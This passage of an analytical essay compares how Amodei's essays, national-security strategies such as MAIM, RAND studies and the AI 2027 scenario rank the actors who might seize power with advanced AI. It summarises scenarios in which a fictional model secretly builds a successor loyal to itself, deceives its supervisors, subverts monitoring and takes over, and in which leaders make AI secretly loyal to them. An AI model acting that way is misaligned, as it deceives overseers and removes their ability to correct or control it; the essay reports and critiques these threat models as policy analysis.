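Amodei discusses wealth, another route to power for companies, separately from the ranking. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2% of American GDP in his day. The same share would now be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already has roughly $700 billion. Amodei can imagine AI companies, chipmakers and related businesses with $3 trillion in annual revenue and a value of $30 trillion. He worries that a few rich people could then control government policy, while ordinary citizens would lose their influence because the economy no longer needed their work. His main reason for ranking companies last doesn't apply here, because little of this would be illegal.

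Counting this route would probably lift companies above the countries with data centres. A defender of the current ranking could argue that control through wealth is less severe, because a legislature can tax a fortune or break up a company, while voters cannot remove an army of drones. That argument assumes voters keep enough influence to make the legislature act, which Amodei doubts. Company leaders may also withhold information from the public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) includes among the essay's warnings the danger that so much money and power will tempt them to play down risks and hide alarming test results.

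### The policies that follow from the order

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, so his first proposal is to stop selling it chips, chip-making tools and data centres. He calls this perhaps the most important single step to take. China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and he expects powerful AI to arrive before it catches up. He would refuse to sell even if powerful AI took much longer, because he thinks China will develop its own chips whether or not others sell to it.

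Amodei also makes an argument for chip controls that doesn't depend on any special distrust of the Chinese Communist Party. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the United States and China were about equally advanced, both would have every reason to keep pushing ahead, whereas a lead of a few years would let democracies spend some of that time on safety. Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. He also warns that controls may speed up China's own chip industry and make cooperation on safety harder, problems that matter more if AI takes a decade or longer to change the balance of power.

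Amodei thinks democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He would allow autonomous weapons and AI strategists but wants strong safeguards, because he fears that a handful of people could otherwise run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI and would treat some of them as crimes against humanity, so The Decoder slightly oversimplifies when it reads him as accepting abroad the same tools that he forbids at home.

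Amodei proposes more specific domestic limits in his later essay. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and might give judges or a legal panel an off switch for those the military uses elsewhere. He would stop the government from buying Americans' data in bulk from private companies. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

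Amodei wants companies to face much closer scrutiny than ordinary corporate governance provides. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, manipulate public opinion through their products, or let one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability. The later essay proposes mandatory outside tests for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. It doesn't list a power grab by a company's own leaders among these dangers, although tests for loss of control might reveal a hidden loyalty in a model. To guard against such leaders, he relies more on the separation of powers inside companies, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

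These policies would change the ranking if they worked. In the hopeful scenario of Anthropic's *2028*, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. The party would then be less of a danger because its rivals would have much better access to advanced AI. But the US government and a few American companies would become more dangerous, since nobody else could match their AI, so the limits on democracies and companies would have to be in place before the lead became large.

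### Whether the order held

Amodei didn't rank anyone when he discussed peace and governance in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He wanted an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply chain for AI, keep chips from its adversaries and achieve military superiority. It would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy, until even its worst adversaries were better off giving up the contest. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* presents this as a chance to both democratize autocracies and end their aggression, treating the two as parts of one problem.

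In 2024, Amodei implied that autocracies were the danger, democracies the remedy, and private AI companies the democracies' close partners. He knew that democracies could backslide, but he hoped that AI would favour democracy everywhere if democracies controlled the most powerful systems. In January 2026 he still wanted a coalition of democracies, but he now listed democracies as the second most serious threat and AI companies as the fourth.

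Four months later, Anthropic's *2028* again put the party first, as the regime "most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism". It doesn't discuss how democratic governments or AI companies might abuse the technology, and it mentions foreign data centres mainly as a way for Chinese companies to get around chip controls, as when Alibaba and ByteDance train models in Southeast Asia. Because the paper is about competition between the United States and China, these omissions don't show that Anthropic had changed its mind, but they do affect the paper's conclusions. Ding objects that it offers only two futures, one with democracies in the lead and one in which authoritarian AI spreads. Neither includes a democracy that wins the competition and then turns its AI on its own citizens, the danger Amodei had ranked second in January.

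*Policy on the AI Exponential* gives that danger much more space. In it, Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, but he doesn't say which of them he fears more. The party is first in both texts, but the order below it comes only from the January essay.

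## National-security strategies that put China first

Amodei explicitly ranked the actors he fears. National-security strategies for AI rarely include such a ranking, but readers can infer one from the opponent each strategy chooses. The clues are whose success it defines as a defeat, which actors it would keep away from chips and models, and which it would entrust with the technology instead. The last clue is probably the best, since people don't usually entrust a dangerous technology to the actor they fear most.

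Strategists mostly write for governments, and advice on how to beat a rival seldom includes a plan for restraining the government being advised. A strategist can therefore leave the US president off a list of dangers without having confidence in presidents.

### Aschenbrenner's essays of 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*, which predicted superintelligence by about 2030. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. The coalition had roughly as many troops and tanks as Iraq, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects AI to produce a century of military progress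 in less than a decade, so even a short lead in AI would give a country far more advanced weapons than its rivals. He thinks the leading country could probably find and disable even a rival's nuclear forces.

He sees the Chinese Communist Party as the main adversary, partly because he thinks it can catch up. In 2024 he rated Chinese models as comparable at best to those of second-tier American labs. But in ten years China had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and it could steal the algorithms it lacked from poorly guarded American companies. It could already make AI chips only two to three times worse for the money than Nvidia's, and he saw a reasonable chance that it would make them on a large scale within a few years. That hasn't happened yet, if Anthropic's figures for Huawei are right.

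Aschenbrenner is more careful about intent than his tone suggests. He lists the Chinese Communist Party's camps for Uyghurs, its censorship and its threats against Taiwan, but says that he doesn't know its intentions and that it might behave responsibly abroad. His argument rests more on how severe the misuse would be. Like Amodei, he fears a dictator whom nobody could overthrow, because obedient robots would have replaced the police and soldiers.

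He also thinks the size of the lead affects safety. With a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months to make sure it could control its AI, but with a two-month lead it would almost certainly keep racing. He calls a safety treaty with China "fanciful" while the race is close, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win, promising noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

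In another essay, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of the effort to build superintelligence in some form by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts like those it has with Boeing. One of his reasons is a domestic threat. He finds it quite plausible that if private companies build superintelligence, individual chief executives could "literally coup the US government" without help from employees, most of whom AI would have replaced. Aschenbrenner, a leading China-first author, raised this concern ten months before Forethought published its threat models.

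Aschenbrenner wants a single central project regardless of who is president, whereas Forethought advises against one. He argues that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the US government for a very long time, even though the American military could seize power today if it wanted to. The special governance structures of AI labs, by contrast, collapsed at their first test.

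Aschenbrenner's own account of dictatorship weakens this argument. If robot soldiers would free a Chinese dictator from the danger of a coup, they would also free an American president from generals who might refuse an illegal order. A defender could reply that Americans would build the robots under supervision, and Aschenbrenner suggests Senate confirmation for key officials and a partnership with allies as additional checks. But he concedes that hardly anyone has worked out what a sane chain of command would look like.

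*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) takes this gap more seriously. Like Aschenbrenner, its authors consider Chinese labs real contenders and discuss a national project to compete with them. But they say that traditional checks and balances weren't designed for so much concentrated power, and they want something like the nuclear chain of command so that no person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. That is a poor model for this purpose, because an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

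### What *Superintelligence Strategy* fears

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win the race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that trying to win outright would invite an attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, had business interests in the field.

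*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, summarizes a strategy that others have proposed against three dangers. A rival state might gain overwhelming military and economic power, terrorists might use AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks, or the AI might escape human control. The strategy has three parts. Nonproliferation means stopping the uncontrolled spread of AI capabilities, including advanced chips. Competitiveness means ensuring that nobody else reaches superintelligence first. Deterrence, which the other two parts depend on, means threatening to sabotage any state's bid for dominance.

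Hendrycks and his coauthors describe the danger from states as what one country could do to another. Their three dangers don't include a president or chief executive who turns AI on fellow Americans. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a long reply to critics by Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja, doesn't raise the possibility of a domestic coup either.

Yet the paper singles out China less than its place in this literature suggests. It argues that a state that builds and controls a highly capable AI threatens the survival of every other major power, even if that state is the United States. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same authors, says that rivals wouldn't stand by if an American monopoly on power were imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja add that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

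### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The authors call their deterrence scheme mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They are concerned about an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They argue that a country that started one might go from a lead of a few months to superintelligence. If it kept control of the result, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even make its rivals' nuclear arsenals useless. Losing control would endanger everyone, including the country's allies.

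Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case. They could begin by covertly sabotaging training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally destroy data centres or the power plants that supply them. Every state knows the others might do this, so none dares to try for a monopoly.

Hendrycks and Khoja think such sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, security at most labs is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Governments could fix these weaknesses, but that would take time and money away from the race.

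The strategy is also meant to make the threats more predictable. Governments would agree on a ladder of escalating responses, discuss which activities would provoke them, and leave their AI projects open enough for others to inspect. Hendrycks and Khoja say that verification could eventually supplement spying and sabotage, though the threat of sabotage would still back any agreement. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, describes the scheme as a country limiting its own AI development and coercing its rivals into doing the same.

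By the logic of MAIM, the strategy's deterrence part, the first target should be the United States, since it has the best AI. The leading country is the danger, whatever its constitution or record of repression. The strategy's other two parts favor the United States, because they are meant to keep it competitive and keep chips from its adversaries. They also undermine the deterrence, since the better the United States competes, the more reason China has to attack its data centres. The authors write in TIME that MAIM is designed to maintain strategic advantage as well as to prevent escalation, but a country can't fully have both if its advantage is what alarms other countries.

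### The factors that put China first

These strategies give the most weight to a state's capability. Russia and North Korea may be as hostile as China, but neither has an AI industry that could overtake America's, so the strategies treat them mainly as thieves, saboteurs or makers of terrible weapons. The second factor is how close a country is to the lead, and only China is close enough that a stolen model or rapid construction could put it ahead.

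Capability and lead alone would put the United States first, however, as the logic of MAIM shows. China comes first only because the authors measure severity from an American position. An American victory would be a catastrophe for the Chinese Communist Party, just as a Chinese victory would be for the United States. Aschenbrenner argues that which country wins should matter to outsiders too, because democracies can correct their errors while dictatorships crush dissent. This is a good reason as long as American institutions survive the arrival of superintelligence, which writers on coups doubt.

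Intent matters much less here than it did in Amodei's list. MAIM requires no judgement about intent, because no state can safely trust another's promises. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, objects to strategies that neglect intent. It complains that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions China only twice, without concern for Beijing's political goals, and that the National Security Strategy of November 2025 treats China mainly as an economic problem. It also finds no substance in the 2026 National Defense Strategy's claim that a decent peace acceptable to China is possible. These criticisms suggest that official US policy differs from China-first thinking.

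### Whether the threat of sabotage would work

Within days of the strategy's publication, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr published one of the earliest detailed critiques, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They doubt that the threat is credible. As Mazarr restates their case, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Spies would struggle to tell how close a rival was to superintelligence, and governments would have no obvious threshold for when to strike. Each side would be close to paranoid about the other, and a misreading could start a war.

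They also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a country that races and is attacked loses much the same thing as one that abandons its project. In an invented example, a government values winning at V, expects sabotage to succeed with probability p, and would suffer an additional loss C if it did. Stopping is worth 0 and racing is worth (1 − p)V − pC, so the threat works only if pC is greater than (1 − p)V. If C is zero, racing is never worse than stopping. With V = 10 and p = 0.8, racing is worth 2 when C is zero, and C would have to exceed 2.5 before stopping became the better choice.

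Hendrycks and Khoja answer, in effect, that C wouldn't be zero. A country that persisted would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research, and other countries could keep moving to harsher measures. They add that MAIM would help even against a rival that refused to stop, because tying the threats to an intelligence recursion would push the rival towards less dangerous methods. This seems right, but a larger C means punishing the other country with more than the loss of its project, and harsher punishment increases the risk of war that worries RAND.

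Abecassis argues that recursive self-improvement could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections run from months to years. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that governments would have more trouble observing one another's progress than the deterrence scheme assumes. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether a decisive lead is likely, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart.

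Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since governments would spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway. But when governments follow a doctrine of acting on suspicion, a mistake can lead to violence more directly.

MAIM is also less like nuclear deterrence than its name implies. Mazarr points out that Cold War stability came from each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless, while MAIM depends on being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons it could use to retaliate.

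The scheme might become more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, warns that AI could improve surveillance and computer security so much that covert sabotage and cyberattacks would stop working. Governments could then threaten each other only with missiles.

### Delaney's estimate

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability. He assumes the United States leads and China does the sabotage. He says the roles could be reversed, and that Russia might have even more reason to attack because it can't compete.

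| Claim | Delaney's probability | A main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | About 70% | Some Chinese nuclear weapons would probably survive and still deter an attack |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China may fear retaliation, or expect to copy American AI quickly |
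| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% | Development could continue in hardened sites, or Washington might think China was bluffing |

Each later figure is conditional on the earlier claims being true, so the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%. Raising each figure by ten percentage points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how someone can find each step likely and the whole argument unlikely.

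Delaney treats whether MAIM will happen and whether it is desirable as separate questions. He thinks its desirability depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers make AI safe, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States. The last judgement involves ranking the two countries. People who fear the Chinese Communist Party far more than the US government will tend to prefer that the United States race ahead, while people who think either government would abuse a monopoly have a stronger reason to want each country to be able to stop the other.

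The two preferences lead to nearly opposite policies. Supporters of MAIM should keep data centres away from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and should deliberately use less than the strongest possible computer security. Those who want the United States to race should harden the data centres and promise severe retaliation. Delaney notes that both camps could support research on verifying agreements and on AI safety.

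### Strategy papers from 2026

The RAND researchers have since moved further away from the goal of winning the race. Mazarr now proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Both would keep investing in AI, improve their intelligence on each other and protect their infrastructure so well that a surprise attack would gain little. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment will let one country dominate the rest. He also cites reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest rather than an approaching moment of defeat.

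Mazarr mainly expects a series of separate emergencies, such as a lethal pathogen, an attack on infrastructure, or AI that causes harm by itself. He thinks few of the deliberate attacks might come from great powers, so China remains the competitor in his strategy but is no longer the most likely source of harm. His ranking and strategy both depend on AI progressing gradually. If automated AI research produced a sudden leap, mutual promises would offer little protection against the country that achieved it.

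David Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026) take a similar position in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first country to succeed will gain a lasting advantage, is itself a serious risk to American security. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that it can deter conflict without disrupting its own progress. Another RAND paper suggests that countries that lose the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they managed its risks better. If so, relative lead deserves less weight, and a Chinese lead of a few months would be less disastrous than Aschenbrenner feared.

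*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) questions the assumption that a country must keep racing because its rival will. It uses game theory to show that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest. The calculation above suggests one way this could happen. A government that expected to lose control of superintelligence would assign V a low or even negative value, so little or no threat would be needed to make it stop. The authors acknowledge that the lack of ways to verify an agreement could still prevent a mutual moratorium.

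The 2026 papers don't agree on a revised ranking. NIPP wants strategists to take China's political aims more seriously, while RAND is more concerned about the AI race and accidents during it.

### Who inside the state gives the orders

Nearly all these arguments treat a country as a single actor with one set of interests. Delaney acknowledges that this is a simplification. He considers it somewhat accurate for China but notes that in the United States, many independent companies make the important decisions about AI. He expects the US government to take a larger role if China begins sabotage, which would make the assumption more realistic. A larger government role would also give more control of AI to the executive branch, whose leader is one of Forethought's main candidates to stage a coup.

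Delaney also simplifies the Chinese side by counting China as disempowered if either the Communist Party loses power or the country ceases to be a great power. These outcomes are very different for Chinese citizens, and some might welcome the first. The party's leaders might risk a war to stay in power, even if the country would be safer without one.

The prediction that the United States would back down depends partly on its government still answering to a public that wants to avoid nuclear war. A president whom voters and Congress could no longer control might accept a much greater risk of nuclear war, particularly if staying in power depended on the AI project. Deterrence between countries may therefore depend on domestic checks on their leaders, which these strategies mostly take for granted.

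Foreign sabotage could conceivably protect Americans from their own leaders. If a chief executive or a president tried to build superintelligence in order to take over the country, China and Russia would have a reason to sabotage the project to protect themselves. But they might have no reason to act against an American ruler who seized power at home with less powerful AI and threatened nobody abroad. Inspections of data centres could show how much computing power a project had, but not whom its AI would obey.

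Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman conclude that the race can also make a domestic power grab easier. Their paper *The Manhattan Trap*, summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, uses game theory to argue that racing to superintelligence increases the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of AI and of undermining liberal democracy. The fear of falling behind also gives a government a reason to merge companies and keep secrets, which would help someone planning a coup.

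Delaney suggests that the United States could reassure China by adopting rules that forbid its AI systems from helping overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build a new AI without that restriction. The rules could also forbid helping to overthrow the American government. He doubts that the United States would restrict itself this much even to reassure other countries, and a president or chief executive who wanted more power at home would have a further reason to refuse.

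## Forecasting scenarios and who ends up in control

A scenario is a detailed story about how the future might go. Its writer has to decide which company builds superintelligence, which rival steals it or catches up, and who gives it orders at the end, whereas a strategy paper can simply say that "the United States" builds it. These choices imply a ranking of the actors, even if the writer never compares them. Readers can easily mistake the choices for findings because they don't see the alternatives the writer rejected.

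*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the best-known story of this kind. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an 80,000 Hours interview about the group's later work, say that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance. Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, and they scrapped the result and started over many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. They first wrote a "race" ending, which seemed the most plausible to them, and then a "slowdown" ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

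### OpenBrain, DeepCent and the White House

The leading company is OpenBrain, an invented American firm whose competitors are three to nine months behind. The scenario uses an invented company to avoid singling out a real one, so it doesn't rank OpenAI against Google or Anthropic. OpenBrain pulls ahead by using AI to do AI research. By September 2027, it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human, and the company is making a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week.

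DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is also fictional. From mid-2026 the Chinese Communist Party merges the country's AI research around it, but China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power and relies heavily on espionage. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. The theft keeps DeepCent close behind OpenBrain. By August, China has too few chips to win, with its share of computing power down to 10%, compared with 20% for OpenBrain alone and 70% for all American companies.

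The White House gains power over OpenBrain gradually. The company briefs officials on Agent-2 because the executive branch is effectively the only actor that could still stop it. The President considers nationalising OpenBrain, but advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it. After the theft, he authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent and puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. By August the government has wiretapped OpenBrain's employees and asked the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres. It has also prepared to transfer other companies' data centres to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, which gives the President emergency powers over industry.

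The remaining checks are weak or late. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only public release as deployment, so the institute learns nothing about models the company keeps internal. American competitors that have fallen behind ask for regulation in July, but OpenBrain already has enough support from the President to avoid it. Congress issues subpoenas in October, after a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against the company. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but drops the idea after employees protest.

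The protest is one of the less convincing parts of the plot. In the scenario, most of OpenBrain's staff stopped being useful in June, so they have little work to withhold. They could still talk to journalists, but Forethought's report on coups gives good reasons to expect automation to weaken this kind of resistance.

The ending then depends on whether the committee keeps using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members switching sides would change the outcome.

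### The race ending

In the race ending, the committee accepts some quick fixes and keeps Agent-4 running. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. Agent-5 then wins its supervisors' trust, mostly by giving them excellent advice. It trades political favours and breaks the rules only when it is extremely confident that nobody will notice. "AI 2027" suggests that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people could have kept control.

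China's leader comes closest to preventing the disaster. He fears that the United States will use AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese researchers have convinced him that the AI itself may be dangerous. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that the United States shouldn't stop while it is winning, and he agrees.

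In 2028 each country's AI convinces its own military that the other side is building terrible new weapons. A year later the two AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries replace them with a jointly designed system called Consensus-1, which actually serves the two AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Leaders keep their titles until then, but they stopped making the decisions long before.

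No person seizes power in this ending, so it is little help in judging which people are most likely to do so. It reflects a judgment that AI with its own aims is more likely to win than any president, executive or party. Humans contribute to that outcome through haste and misplaced trust. A ranking by willingness to take that gamble would put the American leaders above the Chinese one, at least at the story's most important moment.

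### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build a series of safer systems, the first of which reason in English that people can read. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of five other American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. The leaders of those companies cooperate in return for a place in the merged project. The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President, so 10 to 20 people control the most powerful AI in the world.

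The committee shows some restraint. In the 2028 election, it gives both major parties equal access to AI advice, partly from idealism and partly because its members fear whistleblowers. The Vice President wins. Meanwhile, China's AI, which has its own aims, secretly bargains away China's interests to the American AI, which reports the whole conversation to the White House. Around 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless, drone-assisted coup, followed by elections, and much the same happens in other countries. Countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

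The ending where humans keep control of AI therefore still includes the overthrow of a major government, which benefits the United States. The overthrow is presented as part of a generally happy outcome. The Chinese Communist Party would see it very differently, and Delaney's argument about deterrence starts from the party's fear of losing power to an American superintelligence. It would also trouble anyone who thinks the leading country is the main danger.

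The authors think the committee could plausibly either give up its power or keep it. They argue that it can't hold a monopoly on force indefinitely without interfering in politics. If some members expose a plot, Congress might demand control of the AI and eventually return it to the public. But other members might be ambitious, or afraid that a more open government would uncover their past crimes, and AI could offer them an unusually safe and peaceful way to stay in charge. Either way, the authors think the struggle would mostly have been settled in 2028, out of public view.

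AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a second scenario from July 2026, describes the group's first scenario as a prediction of "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". That is harsher than the original, which left open the possibility that the committee would give up its power. If the later description reflects the authors' considered view, the implied ranking puts misaligned AI first and a joint group of American executives and officials second.

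### Why nobody on the committee seizes power

In the scenario, several committee members fantasise about taking over the world, and the authors discuss how they might do it. The main routes resemble Forethought's: a robot army, and AI advisers that help a politician outmanoeuvre everyone else. Formal authority could also become secret control. If the AI's rules require it to obey the chief executive, he could order it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. He could then keep control long after losing the job, even if he had held formal command for only a few months. The authors think the order probably wouldn't even be illegal, so training the AI to follow the law might not stop it from complying.

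A footnote to the scenario describes how the plotters would justify themselves. The chief executive tells himself that he has to act before the President makes the AI personally loyal. The President tells himself that nobody voted for the chief executive and that an executive order would restore democratic authority. Each can present his own power grab as a defence against the other's, so the footnote gives no reason to rank one above the other.

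Court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman provide some evidence that people in the industry have long worried about this. In an old email included in the documents, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever discusses the fear that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could create an AI dictatorship. He also warns Musk against a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. The email shows that AI leaders distrusted one another's ambitions, but it isn't evidence that any of them planned to seize power.

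Nobody in the story goes through with it. Some of those who could are decent people, and others fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. A secret loyalty is also hard to hide in a system whose reasoning people can read. The committee adds rules that the full group must approve changes to the AI's instructions and that every member can see the others' conversations with it.

Readable reasoning and shared logs are reassuring because a government could require these safeguards in advance, but decency and mutual suspicion depend on who happens to be on the committee. The authors count "virtuous people winning power struggles" among the things that have to go right.

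### RAND's four scenarios and later ones

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) sketched four short scenarios for RAND in *AI and Geopolitics*, then asked technologists, policymakers and scholars to criticise them. In "Chinese Surprise", Western policymakers dismiss China's progress until Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announce a major breakthrough. China gets ahead through government funding, data from its huge population, and resources shared between companies and the military. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, China's leaders need American secrets to keep up, and American officials watch them closely.

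RAND's scenario of a US government takeover comes closest to the slowdown ending. Fear of catastrophe leads the government to nationalise AI or regulate it heavily, so that the United States and partners such as Britain monopolise the chips, data centres, algorithms and talent. The authors worry about an arms race and about countries that fall behind economically, but they don't discuss what a president might do to Americans with such a monopoly.

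They also argue that AI lacks obvious inputs that governments could control. If that were right, a president who seized the biggest data centres would gain much less than the President in *AI 2027* does, because the next breakthrough could come from a small group elsewhere. Later events support *AI 2027* on this point. Frontier AI has depended on enormous data centres, and the chip controls that Amodei and others support are based on the assumption that access to computing power matters a great deal.

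Newer scenarios add little about who might seize power. Anthropic's *2028* includes a future in which authoritarian AI spreads, and the 80,000 Hours profile describes a fictional company whose executives steer the government. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, by ten years. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Both countries accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a variation on the deterrence schemes that national-security writers propose. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it.

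| Scenario | Who leads | Who misuses AI | What stops them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | OpenBrain, with White House support | No human seizes power; misaligned AIs take over | Nothing, since the AIs subvert the monitoring |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | OpenBrain, merged with its American rivals | Some committee members are tempted; the whole committee might keep power | Readable reasoning, shared logs, joint approval and fear of betrayal |
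| RAND, US companies lead | American companies | Companies collect data aggressively; disinformation thrives on social media | Very little regulation |
| RAND, US government takeover | The US government and selected allies | No specific abuser | Other governments start rival programmes |
| RAND, Chinese Surprise | Chinese companies and institutes | No specific abuser; US leaders fear China's military advantage | No specific safeguard |
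| RAND, public-private consortium | Governments, companies and researchers together | No specific abuser | Shared standards and testing |
| *AI 2040* | Dozens of companies under a US–China agreement | The plan aims to prevent any takeover | Verification, public research and the threat to destroy data centres |

The blank entries in the table matter as much as the names. RAND was mainly interested in which countries would rise or fall, so it had little reason to describe a domestic power grab. *AI 2040* implies a broad distrust of companies and countries, because it proposes keeping any one of them from getting far ahead. But it relies on the US and Chinese governments to enforce the agreement, which would give both a great deal of authority over AI.

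### What one or two branches can show

A good scenario can show that a route to power is coherent or expose a missing safeguard. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's rules for its AI are vague about who has the final say, and an agreement with Britain fails because of how the company defines one word. Both gaps would be worth closing even if the rest of the story were wrong. Larsen (2026) adds in *Plan A* that an abstract proposal can hide contradictions until someone works through it in detail. He wants many competing scenarios because other plans for managing superintelligence haven't been worked through in comparable depth.

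A scenario can't show that one actor is more likely than another to seize power. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true in full. Suppose the race ending requires six things: an American company leads, AI automates research by 2027, China stays close, the AI develops its own aims, the committee presses ahead, and the two countries' AIs work together. If each were 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be 0.7⁶ ≈ 12%. The other 88% would consist mostly of scenarios nobody wrote, perhaps including one in which a president makes the army's AI personally loyal. Presidential coups could even be more common than AI takeovers among those unwritten scenarios.

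RAND's "Chinese Surprise" scenario, for example, gets about as much space as the other three, even though the experts Pavel and colleagues consulted agreed that China was "highly unlikely" to produce a major new advance in AI. Anyone who inferred a ranking from the four headings would give China far more weight than the experts did.

*AI 2027* acknowledges much of this. It describes its story as one of many possible futures and compares the task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. Its writers thought AI could plausibly advance up to five times faster or slower than in the story. They explored many other branches, offered prizes for alternative scenarios, and said they didn't endorse many of the choices in either ending. Still, their stated goal is predictive accuracy, and they call the story their best guess. It therefore deserves some weight as the judgement of experienced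 forecasters, though much more on the pace of AI than on who controls it.

Their record supports that distinction. In 2021 Kokotajlo predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. *Introducing Plan A*, by his co-author Scott Alexander, credits *AI 2027* with foreseeing how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. These impressive successes don't test the parts of the scenario about committees, coups and elections.

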